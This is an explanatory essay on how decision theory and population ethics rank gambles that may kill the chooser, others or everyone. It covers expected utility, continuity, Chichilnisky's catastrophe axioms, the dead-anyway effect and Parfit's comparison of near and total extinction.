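# Gambles in which the chooser and everyone else may die, and how to compare them

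## What is being compared when a choice may kill the chooser, others or everyone?

Some decisions risk killing both the person who makes them and other people. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend makes such a decision, as does a climber who leads a roped party over thin ice or a government that keeps nuclear weapons. Decision theorists describe these as choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Economists, philosophers and risk analysts have proposed several ways to rank lotteries over deaths, and the proposals conflict even in very simple cases.

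### Four outcomes and three coins

If the others live or die as one group, only four things can happen.

| | The others live | The others die |
|---|---|---|
| **The chooser lives** | all live (*a*) | only the others die (*c*) |
| **The chooser dies** | only the chooser dies (*b*) | all die (*d*) |

The letters stand for probabilities, and a lottery is any set of four for which *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1. The chooser's risk of death is *b* + *d*, and the others' risk is *c* + *d*.

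Treating the others as one block is a simplification. In *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009) represent a lottery as a probability distribution over every possible set of victims, from nobody to the whole population. For *n* people there are 2^*n* such sets, or 4 for two people and 1,024 for ten. But two parties are enough to show most of the difficulties, and *Evaluating life or death prospects* (2012) also starts with two people before moving to larger numbers.

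Suppose now that the chooser has a 50% chance of dying, and so do the others. These probabilities don't determine how the two risks are correlated. If a single coin decides both, everyone lives on heads and everyone dies on tails. If two independent coins are used, one for the chooser and one for the others, each of the four possible outcomes has a probability of a quarter. If the two coins always land on opposite faces, either the chooser or the others die, but never both.

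| | All live | Only the chooser dies | Only the others die | All die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared coin | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two separate coins | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Opposed coins | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each person's chance of death is one half in every row. Individual risks, however accurately we know them, therefore do not fix the lottery. Once both risks stand at one half, the probability *d* that all die can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2. (The rest follows from it: *a* equals *d*, while *b* and *c* each equal 1/2 − *d*.)

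Gajdos and colleagues give a more realistic version. Four passengers are on a sinking boat with a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, or put all four into the lifeboat, which will then sink with probability 1/2. Each passenger has a 1/2 chance of dying either way. But exactly two people die if the skipper draws lots, while either nobody or all four die if everyone boards the lifeboat.

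*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* examines whether the certain loss of one unidentified life among *N* people is equivalent to *N* independent risks of 1/*N* each. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but the possible death tolls differ, even in large populations. With a thousand people, the independent risks leave about a 37% chance that nobody dies and about a 26% chance that two or more do.

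### Expected value

The simplest way to rank lotteries is by the expected value of some objective quantity, such as lives or life-years, which is the sum of its amount in each outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. With one chooser and *N* others, the shared coin gives ½ × (*N* + 1) expected deaths. The opposed coins and the separate coins both give ½ × 1 + ½ × *N*, which is the same number.

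The three coins have the same expected deaths because expected deaths are the sum of everybody's individual risks, and those risks are the same for each coin. The same holds for expected life-years, or any other quantity totalled person by person. Gajdos and colleagues observe that expected lives saved and average individual risk are the common measures for safety policy. Neither measure can distinguish the three coins, so anyone who thinks that one is better or worse than another needs some further consideration.

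### Expected utility and its scale

Expected utility has the same form, with a utility for each outcome in place of a count of lives:

EU = *a* × u(all live) + *b* × u(only the chooser dies) + *c* × u(only the others die) + *d* × u(all die).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, most contemporary decision theorists take utility to be a measure of preference, not an amount of pleasure or money. The preferences need not be selfish. A parent may prefer dying to letting a child die, but the theory also allows the opposite preference, so the two middle outcomes can be ranked in either order.

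Ranking the outcomes from best to worst does not settle a choice, however. Suppose a bystander on a beach sees one person drowning. If the bystander stays ashore, the other person certainly dies. If the bystander swims out, both live with probability 0.6 and both die with probability 0.4. If the survival of both has utility 1 and the death of both has utility 0, swimming out has an expected utility of 0.6. A bystander for whom surviving alone has utility 0.5 should swim, and one for whom it has utility 0.7 should stay. These two bystanders rank the three outcomes in the same order, but they differ in how close surviving alone comes in value to the survival of both.

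Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the spacing between outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with holiday destinations. In the beach case, we ask the bystander what chance of saving both would make the swim exactly as good as surviving alone. If the answer is 3/4, surviving alone has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

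The method works only if some such chance exists. This condition, called continuity, is one of four in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It requires that when a person ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one in between. The other three conditions are completeness (the person can compare any two lotteries), transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C) and independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged). Someone whose preferences meet all four chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

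The 0 and 1 at the ends of the scale are arbitrary. If the death of both were 1 and the survival of both were 5, surviving alone would be 4, and every decision would stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure with different zeros and degrees of different sizes. A utility of zero for everyone's death therefore only marks where the scale begins, and doesn't mean that everyone's death is neutral or that it matters less than an outcome with a negative number.

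Changing the scale does not change the ratio between two differences. On both scales above, the drop from "both live" to "the bystander survives alone" is a quarter of the drop from "both live" to "both die". A claim that one catastrophe is a thousand times worse than another makes sense only as a comparison of losses from a common starting point.

The scale is also limited to one person. Two people may give the same answers about every lottery, even though the outcomes range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other. Preferences alone therefore do not justify adding the chooser's utilities to those of the others. A total for the whole group requires an assumption about how different people's scales compare.

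### Curved utility

Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that money has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further coin is worth less to its owner than the last. A lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing has an expected value of 10,000 ducats for anyone, but a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 for it and a pauper should not. A graph of utility against money therefore rises less and less steeply, and expected utility theory represents risk aversion by this flattening.

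Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, considers a gamble that pays $16 or $4 with equal probability, so its expected value is $10. If utility is the square root of the amount, the gamble's expected utility is ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3, which is the utility of $9. Someone with this utility function would exchange the gamble for any sure sum above $9, giving up as much as $1 of expected value to avoid the risk.

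The square root is one of a family of curves with a single parameter, gamma (γ), which sets how fast extra amounts lose value. For γ other than one, the utility of an amount *x* is *x*^(1−γ)/(1−γ); at γ = 1 it is the logarithm of *x*. In Bovens's gamble the sure equivalent is $10 at γ = 0 (where the curve is a straight line), $9 at γ = ½, $8 at γ = 1 and $6.40 at γ = 2. As γ grows without limit, the sure equivalent approaches $4, the worst prize.

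The position of zero matters on the scale of prizes, unlike on the utility scale. If we add $9 to both prizes, the sure equivalent at γ = ½ goes up by about $9.51, because the utility curve bends less at higher amounts. Anyone who models utility as a curved function of money, survivors or years therefore has to specify what counts as zero.

We can make utility a curved function of the number of survivors in the same way. If we count survivors, the bystander gets 1 for certain by staying ashore and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average by swimming, so expected value favours swimming. If we take the square root of the number of survivors, staying still gives 1 but swimming gives 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85, so staying is better. The preference switches at a γ of about 0.26, which is a mild curve.

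The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility do not settle whether it is reasonable to be averse to risk in lives. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, imagines someone who cares only about saving lives, always prefers to save more of them and values each one equally. Even this person can satisfy the axioms with any degree of aversion to risk, or of appetite for it. The axioms do not even rule out preferring a 1% chance of saving 1,001 lives to saving 1,000 for certain. Some decision theorists reply that attitudes to risk in such goods are a matter for ethics. Tarsney answers that somebody still has to work out which attitudes are reasonable, whichever discipline the question belongs to. That seems right, because a theory that permits every attitude to risk gives very little help when lives are at stake.

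A theory can also represent caution without curvature. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, for example, lets a chooser give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

### Stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance compares lotteries using only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, without utilities or an attitude to risk. Lottery A stochastically dominates lottery B if, for every outcome, A offers at least as high a chance as B of something at least that good, and for some outcome a higher chance. In Tarsney's example, one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates because it offers the same chance of at least $1 and a better chance of $2, even though it loses if the coin lands heads and the first ticket wins. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed normative theory of choice that permits choosing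 a dominated option, and Buchak's theory is among those that forbid it.

The weakness of dominance is that it ranks so few pairs of gambles. For someone who puts "all live" first and "all die" last, it can't rank any two of the three coin gambles. The shared coin has the highest chance of both the best and the worst outcome, the opposed coins have no chance of either, and the separate coins lie between.

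Comparing these lotteries is even harder when people rank the outcomes differently, because they can apply the same dominance principle correctly and reach opposite verdicts. If the only change to a lottery is that some probability moves from "only the chooser dies" to "only the others die", the new lottery dominates the old one for a chooser who puts their own survival first, but the old one dominates for a parent who would rather die than lose a child.

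People may disagree about which outcome is worst. If the drowning person is the bystander's child, the bystander may think that outliving the child would be worse than dying in the attempt. Swimming then dominates staying ashore, even if the chance of saving both is only one in a hundred. Gajdos and colleagues mention a related belief, that death is easier to face in company, as a reason soldiers might patrol together and risk dying together. For anyone who thinks it worse for only one side to die than for everyone to die, the shared coin dominates the other two. An impartial observer who counts survivors will reject that ranking, because it places an outcome with no survivors above one with survivors.

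Tarsney thinks that dominance can do more than this. A chooser who cares about the total value in the world is usually very unsure how much value the world holds apart from the present choice. He proves that adding the same uncertainty to every option, if there is enough of it and it has the right shape, can make the option with the higher expected value dominant where it was not before. This happens less easily when the higher expected value depends on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. But the result assumes that the outcomes already have values on a common scale, so it does not help people who disagree about how to rank the four outcomes.

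### Whose risk it is to take

To rank such lotteries, we need values for the four outcomes, an attitude to risk, and a view on who is entitled to take the risk. The third does not follow from the first two.

Bovens shows this with a case from food safety. Three people can eat an unregulated food, which gives each of them a one-in-three chance of death (utility 0) and otherwise leaves them in good health (utility 1). Alternatively, a policy analyst can regulate the food, which removes the danger but has drawbacks that leave everyone with a sure utility of 2/3. Each of the three maximises expected utility, and so is indifferent between the two options. The analyst may still prefer regulation, because she is unwilling to accept the risk on their behalf. If she applies the square-root curve to each person's prospect, she values the unregulated food at 4/9 and the regulated food at 2/3. She has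 the same facts and utilities as they do, but she is more cautious because the lives at risk are not hers.

Responsibility, however, can be a reason to treat equal risks differently. Bovens compares base-jumping with urban cycling and supposes that they cause equal numbers of deaths. He thinks it reasonable to spend a safety budget on the cyclists, since the jumpers knowingly take on much higher risks. The chooser in a four-outcome lottery is often like the jumper because they chose the danger, while the others may have had no say. On that view, a one-half chance of death need not count equally for the chooser and for the others, even if each death would be equally bad.

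## Can a death, or everyone's death, be given a finite value?

We could put a number on the outcome in which the bystander alone survives only because some chance of saving both people was exactly as good. The continuity axiom guarantees that such a chance exists, and the textbook objection to it uses death as the counterexample.

### Continuity when the worst outcome is death

By continuity, when three outcomes are ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst, with a nonzero chance of each, is exactly as good as the middle one. In an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow, the outcomes are five cents, two cents and death. Most people rank them in that order, so some chance of death must be small enough to be worth accepting for an extra three cents. Arrow admitted that this may sound "outrageous at first blush". In *Valuing life*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011)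 calculate how small that chance would be. If preventing one death is worth $5.5 million, a figure they take from the US Environmental Protection Agency, an extra three cents offsets a risk of death of about five in a billion.

The usual defence of the continuity axiom is that people already accept small risks of death for small gains. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* gives the example of someone who crosses back over a street to pick up a dropped £5 note, at some risk of being killed by a car. If death were infinitely bad, any added chance of it would outweigh the £5.

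Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, accept that people take such risks but deny that this establishes continuity. Defenders of continuity present it as a requirement of rationality, so they must show that *refusing* the risk is unreasonable, and the fact that some people accept it can't show that. Stefánsson adds that someone who goes back for the note may not even think of death.

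A better argument is based on repeated choices. Someone who turns down a dollar a million times, each time to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, gives up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that a single decision need not be irrational just because it would be irrational as a policy. That is true, but it doesn't help much with risks that most people take repeatedly, such as crossing roads.

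The philosopher Larry Temkin approached the problem through a chain of small steps. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found his proof flawed and supplied a better one. The chain starts at an income of over a million dollars a year and descends a dollar at a time to nothing. Continuity seems plausible between neighbouring incomes, since a good enough chance of gaining a dollar makes up for the risk of losing one. The worse prize in each gamble is exactly as good as another gamble with a still worse prize, and we can substitute the one for the other all the way down. The second-highest income is then exactly as good as a compound lottery that offers at best one dollar more and at worst destitution. With five outcomes and a 90% chance of the better prize at every step, the worst outcome has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

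Stefánsson shows that rejecting the controversial substitution step isn't enough to avoid this result. It returns if a somewhat better chance of the good prize can always make up for a slightly worse bad outcome. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect the harmless-looking assumption about neighbours, because it resembles the claim in the old heap puzzle that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap.

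We can build a similar chain for death by shortening a life one day at a time, and for everyone's death by bringing the end of humanity forward one day at a time. Someone who says death is beyond all trade-offs has to find a break somewhere in those chains, but no particular day looks like the right place for it. A chain that removes survivors one by one is different because its last step leaves nobody, so putting the break there is at least coherent.

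### Minus infinity and lexical priority

Suppose we drop continuity and give death a utility of minus infinity. A gamble with a chance *p* of death and an ordinary utility *u* otherwise then has the expected utility

(1 − *p*) × *u* + *p* × (−∞) = −∞

for every *p* above zero. A 1% chance of death and a 99% chance both come out at minus infinity, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the 1%. Nor is this a problem only for daredevils. Every option open to a living person carries some chance of death, so all of them tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory, and infinitely good prizes cause similar trouble.

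The same thing happens if only the outcome "all die" is infinitely bad. The shared coin, which has a one-half chance of killing everyone, ties with the two separate coins, which have a one-quarter chance of doing so.

Under lexical priority, the chooser compares the chances of death first and considers money, comfort or anything else only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. This rule correctly ranks a 1% chance of death as better than a 99% chance, without using an infinite number. Hausner gave the classic treatment of such orderings in 1954.

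But two options almost never carry exactly the same chance of death, so the tie-breaker rarely matters. A person who followed the rule would spend a whole fortune to cut their risk of death from two in a billion to one in a billion. They could go to a restaurant only if the journey was no more dangerous than staying at home.

Applied to everyone's death, the rule can go badly wrong. Let the "others" be the rest of humanity, and compare the opposed coins with a gamble in which everyone lives except for a one-in-a-billion chance that all die. The opposed coins never kill everyone, so a rule that first minimises the chance of "all die" must select them. Yet they kill somebody for certain, and half the time they kill everybody on Earth except the chooser. (Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, also breaks continuity, as Stefánsson notes.)

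Stefánsson proposes an intermediate view, distance continuity, on which no chance of a small gain justifies risking a catastrophe, but a chance of a large enough gain can. In his example, ten outcomes are ranked from worst to best, only the worst is catastrophic, and a large enough gain is one of at least seven places. A person may then risk the catastrophe for a chance to move from the third-worst outcome to the best, but not from the fourth-worst to the best. He concedes that counting places is a crude way to measure gains. He also thinks that refusing every risk of catastrophe, however large the possible gain, is too extreme, although some people who reject continuity may hold that view.

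### Chichilnisky's axioms

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky also wants to keep death finite while allowing people to refuse tiny risks of it. Her target is Arrow's version of the axiom, monotone continuity. It says that if a person prefers one lottery to another, we can change what happens in a sufficiently improbable event, even to something terrible, without reversing the preference. Chichilnisky (2009), in *Catastrophic risks*, calls any ranking with this property insensitive to rare events, and she replaces the axiom with its negation. Her three axioms require that a ranking of lotteries be

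- sensitive to rare events,
- sensitive to frequent events, and
- linear and continuous, where two lotteries count as close only if their outcomes are close in practically every state of the world, and not merely on average.

The word "insensitive" is a little misleading for expected utility, which counts a one-in-a-billion disaster at one billionth of its badness. That can decide the choice if the disaster is bad enough. But under expected utility, the influence of a disaster of fixed badness must shrink towards zero as its probability does.

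Chichilnisky proves that every ranking which satisfies her axioms has the form

*W* = λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (a term for extreme events),

with λ strictly between 0 and 1. The second term gives weight to rare extremes however improbable they are. When there are only finitely many options, Chanel and Chichilnisky compare the criterion to a mixture of expected utility and maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Where no rare catastrophe is possible, the second term drops out and ordinary expected utility remains.

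Unlike lexical priority, this gives the extreme term only limited weight, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Whether a given chance of death is acceptable therefore depends on what else the lottery offers. A small enough chance of death is acceptable for a billion dollars, even if no chance is small enough to accept for one cent.

### A billion pills

Chanel and Chichilnisky support these axioms with an experiment. In February 1998 they e-mailed the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics and asked them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would get a million French francs, tax-free. (The paper's main text converts this to $220,000, but the exchange rate in its footnote gives about $170,000.) Of the 64 people who answered, 33 said they would not take a pill.

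About half of the respondents refused $220,000 to take a pill with a one-in-a-billion risk of death. If a life is worth *L* dollars and utility is linear in money, the pill has an expected cost of *L* ÷ 1,000,000,000 and an expected gain of almost exactly $220,000, so refusing it makes sense only if *L* is above $220 trillion. The usual estimates that the paper cites run from $1.7 million to $7 million. Even at $7 million, the expected cost of the risk is less than one cent.

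They were numerate, since 84% had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. When Chanel and Chichilnisky repeated the question in January 2009, 77 of 120 people refused. Of the 57 who answered both times, 12 had switched from yes to no and three from no to yes. Nine of these 15 had had children in between. One of them no longer wanted to add even a tiny risk to the lives of two children. Another had switched from no to yes after reflecting that everyday life brings much bigger risks for smaller rewards.

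The person who switched to yes had a point, because someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death this year runs a one-in-a-billion risk of dying about every 30 seconds.

The step from a refusal to $220 trillion is open to challenge, however, because it multiplies the prize by a billion as if every dollar were worth the same to the respondent. A refusal shows only that death is more than about a billion times as bad as the prize is good, and the prize may do the respondent very little good. One respondent, by 2009 married with twins, was "fully happy" and wanted nothing more. Three others found the amount too small, and another would have accepted if close to absolute poverty. People who would take the pill for more money do not treat death as infinitely bad. The question was also hypothetical, so nobody actually had to turn down the money.

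Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, test how far curved utility can explain the refusals. They treat life as a stock of wealth that a person loses by dying, so an extra $220,000 adds little utility. With an exponential curve, a refusal is compatible with valuing life at between $1.7 million and $7 million, and a coin toss between $100 and $200 is still worth $149.98, a sensible figure. A power curve can also explain the refusals, but it makes the coin toss worth only about $110. Ordinary risk aversion can therefore account for refusing one pill in a billion, but not for refusing at any probability, as Blasco and Chichilnisky report some subjects would.

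Chichilnisky's criterion can give life a finite value and still reject the gamble however many harmless pills there are. Suppose life is worth $3 million, the prize is $220,000, and the extreme term equals the worst outcome, which in this model is dying with only the prize. As the number of harmless pills grows without limit, the value of the gamble approaches λ × $3,000,000 + $220,000. For any λ below about 0.93, this is less than $3 million, so the person always refuses. If λ is 0.9, the prize must exceed $300,000 before adding enough harmless pills would make the gamble acceptable.

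The experiment gives this criterion only weak support, because λ can be chosen to fit people who take the pill, people who refuse it and people who would refuse it at any odds. The calculation also treats refusal as safe, but someone who refuses the pill may still die today, without the prize, so the worst outcome of refusing is no better than the worst outcome of accepting. Once both options include a possible death, the extreme term no longer counts against the pill. To justify refusal under this criterion, one would have to explain why death from a poisoned pill is a catastrophe and death in an accident on the way to work is not. Chichilnisky cites research on fear suggesting that people react to frightening events in an all-or-nothing way, which may well explain why people refuse but doesn't show that refusing is reasonable.

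### Money is worth less to the dead

Expected utility can handle death more simply by letting the value of money depend on whether its owner is alive. A puzzle by the economist Richard Zeckhauser shows how much difference this makes. A person has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver and may first pay to have one bullet removed. Should they pay more if the gun holds one bullet or if it holds four?

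Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet. Now suppose that money is worthless to the dead, and set the utility of death at zero. With one bullet, a player with wealth *w* survives with probability 5/6. The most they should pay for complete safety is the sum *x* for which

*u*(*w* − *x*) = 5/6 × *u*(*w*).

With four bullets the chance of survival is 2/6, and removing one raises it to 3/6. The most they should pay is the sum *y* for which 3/6 × *u*(*w* − *y*) = 2/6 × *u*(*w*), or

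*u*(*w* − *y*) = 2/3 × *u*(*w*).

Since 2/3 is less than 5/6, *y* is larger than *x*. If utility is the square root of wealth and the player has $36,000, the player would pay up to $11,000 to remove the only bullet (*x*) and up to $20,000 to remove one of four (*y*). Each payment raises the chance of survival by 1/6, but a player who removes one of four bullets still has an even chance of dying, and so has less use for the money.

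The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test* (2011) reaches a related result without algebra. Removing both bullets from a six-shooter that holds two is worth the same as removing the only bullet from a three-shooter, since each eliminates a one-third chance of death. Now suppose the player first tosses a coin and is executed if it lands tails. Removing the three-shooter's bullet should still be worth the same, because the payment matters only to a player who survives the toss. A coin toss followed by a three-shooter with one bullet carries the same chance of death as a six-shooter with four. So removing one bullet from a six-shooter that holds four is worth as much as removing both from one that holds two.

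*Zeckhauser's roulette* states two conditions for this argument: the player has no heirs, and any money left at death disappears. It also offers a defence of the common answer. A player who died because they were too stingy to buy complete safety would feel especially foolish, whereas a player with three bullets left would have risked death either way. If that feeling is part of the outcome's value, the two one-third risks are no longer the same. But the player would have to feel it before dying, since the dead cannot feel regret.

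The changing value of money also explains why a price can be infinite even when death is only finitely bad. The table gives the smallest payment that would persuade the same player, who has $36,000 and square-root utility, to accept a risk of death.

| Risk of death | Utility at stake, as a share of the total | Smallest acceptable payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | about $730 |
| 50% | 50% | $108,000 |
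| 90% | 90% | about $3.6 million |
| 100% | 100% | no sum is enough |

The utility at stake rises in proportion to the risk of death, while the payment a person would demand for taking that risk grows without limit. In *How to value a person's life*, the philosopher John Broome objects that money is an inconsistent measure here, because it is worth less and less to the person who receives it as the risk increases. Refusing to accept certain death for any sum therefore does not show that death is infinitely bad.

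### The dead-anyway effect and heirs

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect. For a very small cut in a risk *p*, the most a person will pay per unit of risk is

(utility alive − utility dead) ÷ [(1 − *p*) × value of a dollar alive + *p* × value of a dollar dead].

If a dollar is worth nothing to the dead, only the first term in the denominator remains, and the price doubles as the risk goes from almost nothing to 50%. At 99% it is a hundred times as high as at almost no risk. Someone with a fatal disease may therefore rationally spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure. For larger cuts in risk, another effect lowers the price, because a person who pays a lot becomes poorer and each further dollar hurts more. Pratt and Zeckhauser want governments to correct for the dead-anyway effect when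 public money pays for the treatment, because taxpayers still value their dollars even though the patient's own dollars may be nearly worthless to the patient.

Heirs change the calculation because money can still do some good after its owner dies. Suppose that, in the roulette puzzle, a dollar left to the player's children is worth as much as a dollar spent while alive. Paying is then an equal loss whether or not the player survives. Since removing any one bullet is worth one-sixth of the difference in value between living and dying, *x* and *y* are equal. If the children would need the money more than the living parent does, *y* is smaller than *x*, and the answer most people give becomes rational.

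This case is plausible because a parent's death also ends the parent's earnings, so the family may be poorest when the inheritance arrives. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, show that a parent in this position who cannot buy life insurance may be willing to pay less for survival as the risk rises. In their model, someone with no wish to leave money to anyone is always willing to pay more as the risk rises. The evidence they cite is inconclusive. In one questionnaire study, bids were usually larger when the initial risk was smaller, while a large panel study found no significant effect of age or recent hospital stays on the value of money.

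If everyone dies, the chooser's heirs die too. Suppose one pull of the trigger decides whether a parent, the children and everybody else live or die. Money the parent saves by not paying to remove a bullet is useless if the gun goes off, so the heirless equations apply again and *y* exceeds *x*. A parent who would hold back money from a desperate operation to leave something to the family has no reason to do so when the family faces the same danger. Life insurance doesn't help either, because nobody would be left to pay the claim or receive it.

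### Bets on the end of the world

People often test a forecast by asking the forecaster to bet on it. This works for most events because the price someone will pay for a ticket depends on how likely they think it is to pay out. But a ticket that pays $100 if humanity is extinct in ten years is worth nothing, however likely the buyer thinks extinction is. The opposite ticket, which pays $100 if humanity survives, doesn't test the forecast either if buyers pay only after the ten years. Someone who gives survival a 10% chance should still agree to pay $99, since in the other 90% of cases neither the price nor the prize matters.

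Paying the pessimist in advance partly solves the problem that nobody can collect on a bet after extinction. The optimist hands over $100 now, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. Ignoring ordinary interest, a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should be willing to promise up to about $111, since they see only a 90% chance of having to pay it. But this is a loan at roughly one percentage point a year above the normal rate, and someone who was just impatient, or who didn't plan to repay, would make the same offer. A pessimist who put the chance at 50% could promise $200, or about seven extra points a year, which would be harder to explain by those motives. The optimist also has to trust someone who expects the world to end to keep enough money for the repayment, and the pessimist has to enjoy the $100 before the ten years are up.

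## How much worse is it if everyone dies than if some survive?

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asks readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to say the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

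His reason was that most of civilisation's possible history is still ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole history were a single day, only a fraction of a second would have passed. Survivors of a war might continue this history after an interruption, but it would end if everyone died.

### A worked example

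Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that each has 40 years left. A war that killed everyone would take 320 billion years of life, and one that killed 99% would take 316.8 billion. The first loss is about 1.01 times the second, so someone who counted only lost years of life would find a 1% risk of the first war about as bad as a 1.01% risk of the second.

If we add a future of a trillion (10^12) lives of 70 years each, and assume that the survivors of the 99% war would rebuild, then this future disappears only if everyone dies. At 100 million births a year, a trillion lives would take ten thousand years, a tiny part of Parfit's billion years. The total war now destroys 70.32 trillion life-years, about 222 times as many as the 99% war. A 0.1% risk of everyone dying is then about as bad as a 22% risk of 99% dying.

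If we leave out future lives, Parfit's first step, from peace to the 99% war, is 99 times as large as his second, from that war to extinction. If we count them, the second step is 221 times as large as the first. The steps are equal at about 4.5 billion future lives, which is fewer than the number of people alive today. Anyone who gives future lives full weight can therefore agree with Parfit that the second step is bigger without believing in a vast future, but agreeing that it is "very much greater" does require that belief.

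The ratio of 222 depends heavily on the assumption that the survivors rebuild. If the 99% war had a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity anyway, its expected loss would rise to about 7.3 trillion life-years, and the ratio would fall below ten.

### How the gap depends on whose lives count

The table applies several views to the same numbers.

| View | Loss if 99% die | Loss if all die | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
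| Pure self-interest, with an average chance of surviving | 39.6 years | 40 years | 1.01 |
| Person-affecting view | 316.8 billion | 320 billion | 1.01 |
| Impersonal total view | 316.8 billion | 70.32 trillion | 222 |
| Critical level of 60 years | 316.8 billion | 10.32 trillion | 33 |
| Critical level of 71 years | 316.8 billion | a gain of 680 billion | negative |

Someone who cares only about their own years of life is indifferent between being the only one to die and dying with everyone else. In the four-outcome table, they would rank "only the chooser dies" equal to "all die". They would also rank "all live" equal to "only the others die", unless being left alone would make their own life worse.

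The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, the absence of the trillion future people after the total war is no loss to anyone, because they would never exist. Many people find this natural, and Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, reports the common objection to utilitarianism that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. On the other side, Jeff McMahan (1986) criticises a consequentialist argument about nuclear deterrence that asks only whether Americans would be better "red or dead", because it leaves out people in other countries and, perhaps more importantly, the effect of a nuclear war on future generations.

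The impersonal total view counts the lives of all possible future people. If "the others" are the rest of humanity, then on this view "only the others die" is almost as bad as "all die", because a lone survivor cannot have descendants. One more or one fewer death hardly matters unless it determines whether enough people survive to continue the species.

Parfit expects two groups to agree with him. One is classical utilitarians, who hold this view about happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries. They can accept Parfit's ranking without adding up life-years, but they have no use for the ratio of 222.

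An average view ranks outcomes by the average quality of life. If the average covers only the people alive afterwards, it is undefined when everyone dies, because it would mean dividing zero total well-being by zero people. The expected value of a gamble that might kill everyone is then undefined too.

The average is defined if it covers everyone who ever lives, including the dead. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, with lives worth 40 good years on average, and that a trillion future lives would be worth 60 each. If those people live, the average rises to about 58. Ten times as many future lives would raise it only to just under 60, so beyond some point a longer future hardly matters. And if future lives were worth 39 good years each, extinction would be better by this measure, even though every one of those lives was worth living.

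Parfit rejects average views because of what they imply about suffering. In one imagined hell, ten people suffer great agony for fifty years. In another, ten million people suffer the same agony for fifty years minus a day. On the average view, the first hell is worse, although the second contains nearly a million times as much suffering.

A critical-level view sets a level of well-being that a new life must exceed to make the world better, and counts each new life as its well-being minus that level. In the example, a critical level of 60 good years gives each future life of 70 years a value of 10, so extinction is about 33 times as bad as the 99% war. At a level of 70, future lives add nothing, and the ratio returns to 1.01. Just above 70.32, future lives subtract more than the 320 billion years that existing people would lose, so extinction becomes an improvement. A small change in the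 critical level, which nobody knows how to measure, can therefore change extinction from a catastrophe to an improvement.

Another proposal is that more happy lives make the world better only up to some limit in each period, whereas the badness of suffering has no limit. Parfit imagines huge populations in which everyone has an excellent life except one person in every ten billion, who has a disease that makes life not worth living. Suppose the happy lives in each century add the maximum of 1,000 units, and each wretched life subtracts one. If ten billion people live in each of 2,000 centuries, every century totals 999, which is very good. If the same 20 trillion people all live in one century, the total is −1,000, and it would be better if none of them existed. The two cases differ only in when people live. Parfit calls this the Absurd Conclusion and says that he cannot believe it.

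### If the future would be bad

The total view makes extinction terrible only if the future would be good on balance. Suppose each of the trillion future lives in the example is worse than nothing by the equivalent of one good year. Together they subtract a trillion life-years, while existing people would lose only 320 billion by dying. On the total view, the war that kills everyone is then better than peace. The same is true whenever the average future life is worse than nothing by more than about four months of good life.

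Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit later became hesitant. In the last book published in his lifetime, Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Others are much gloomier. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people and no more conscious life at all. Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because humans torment so many animals and will probably torment more.

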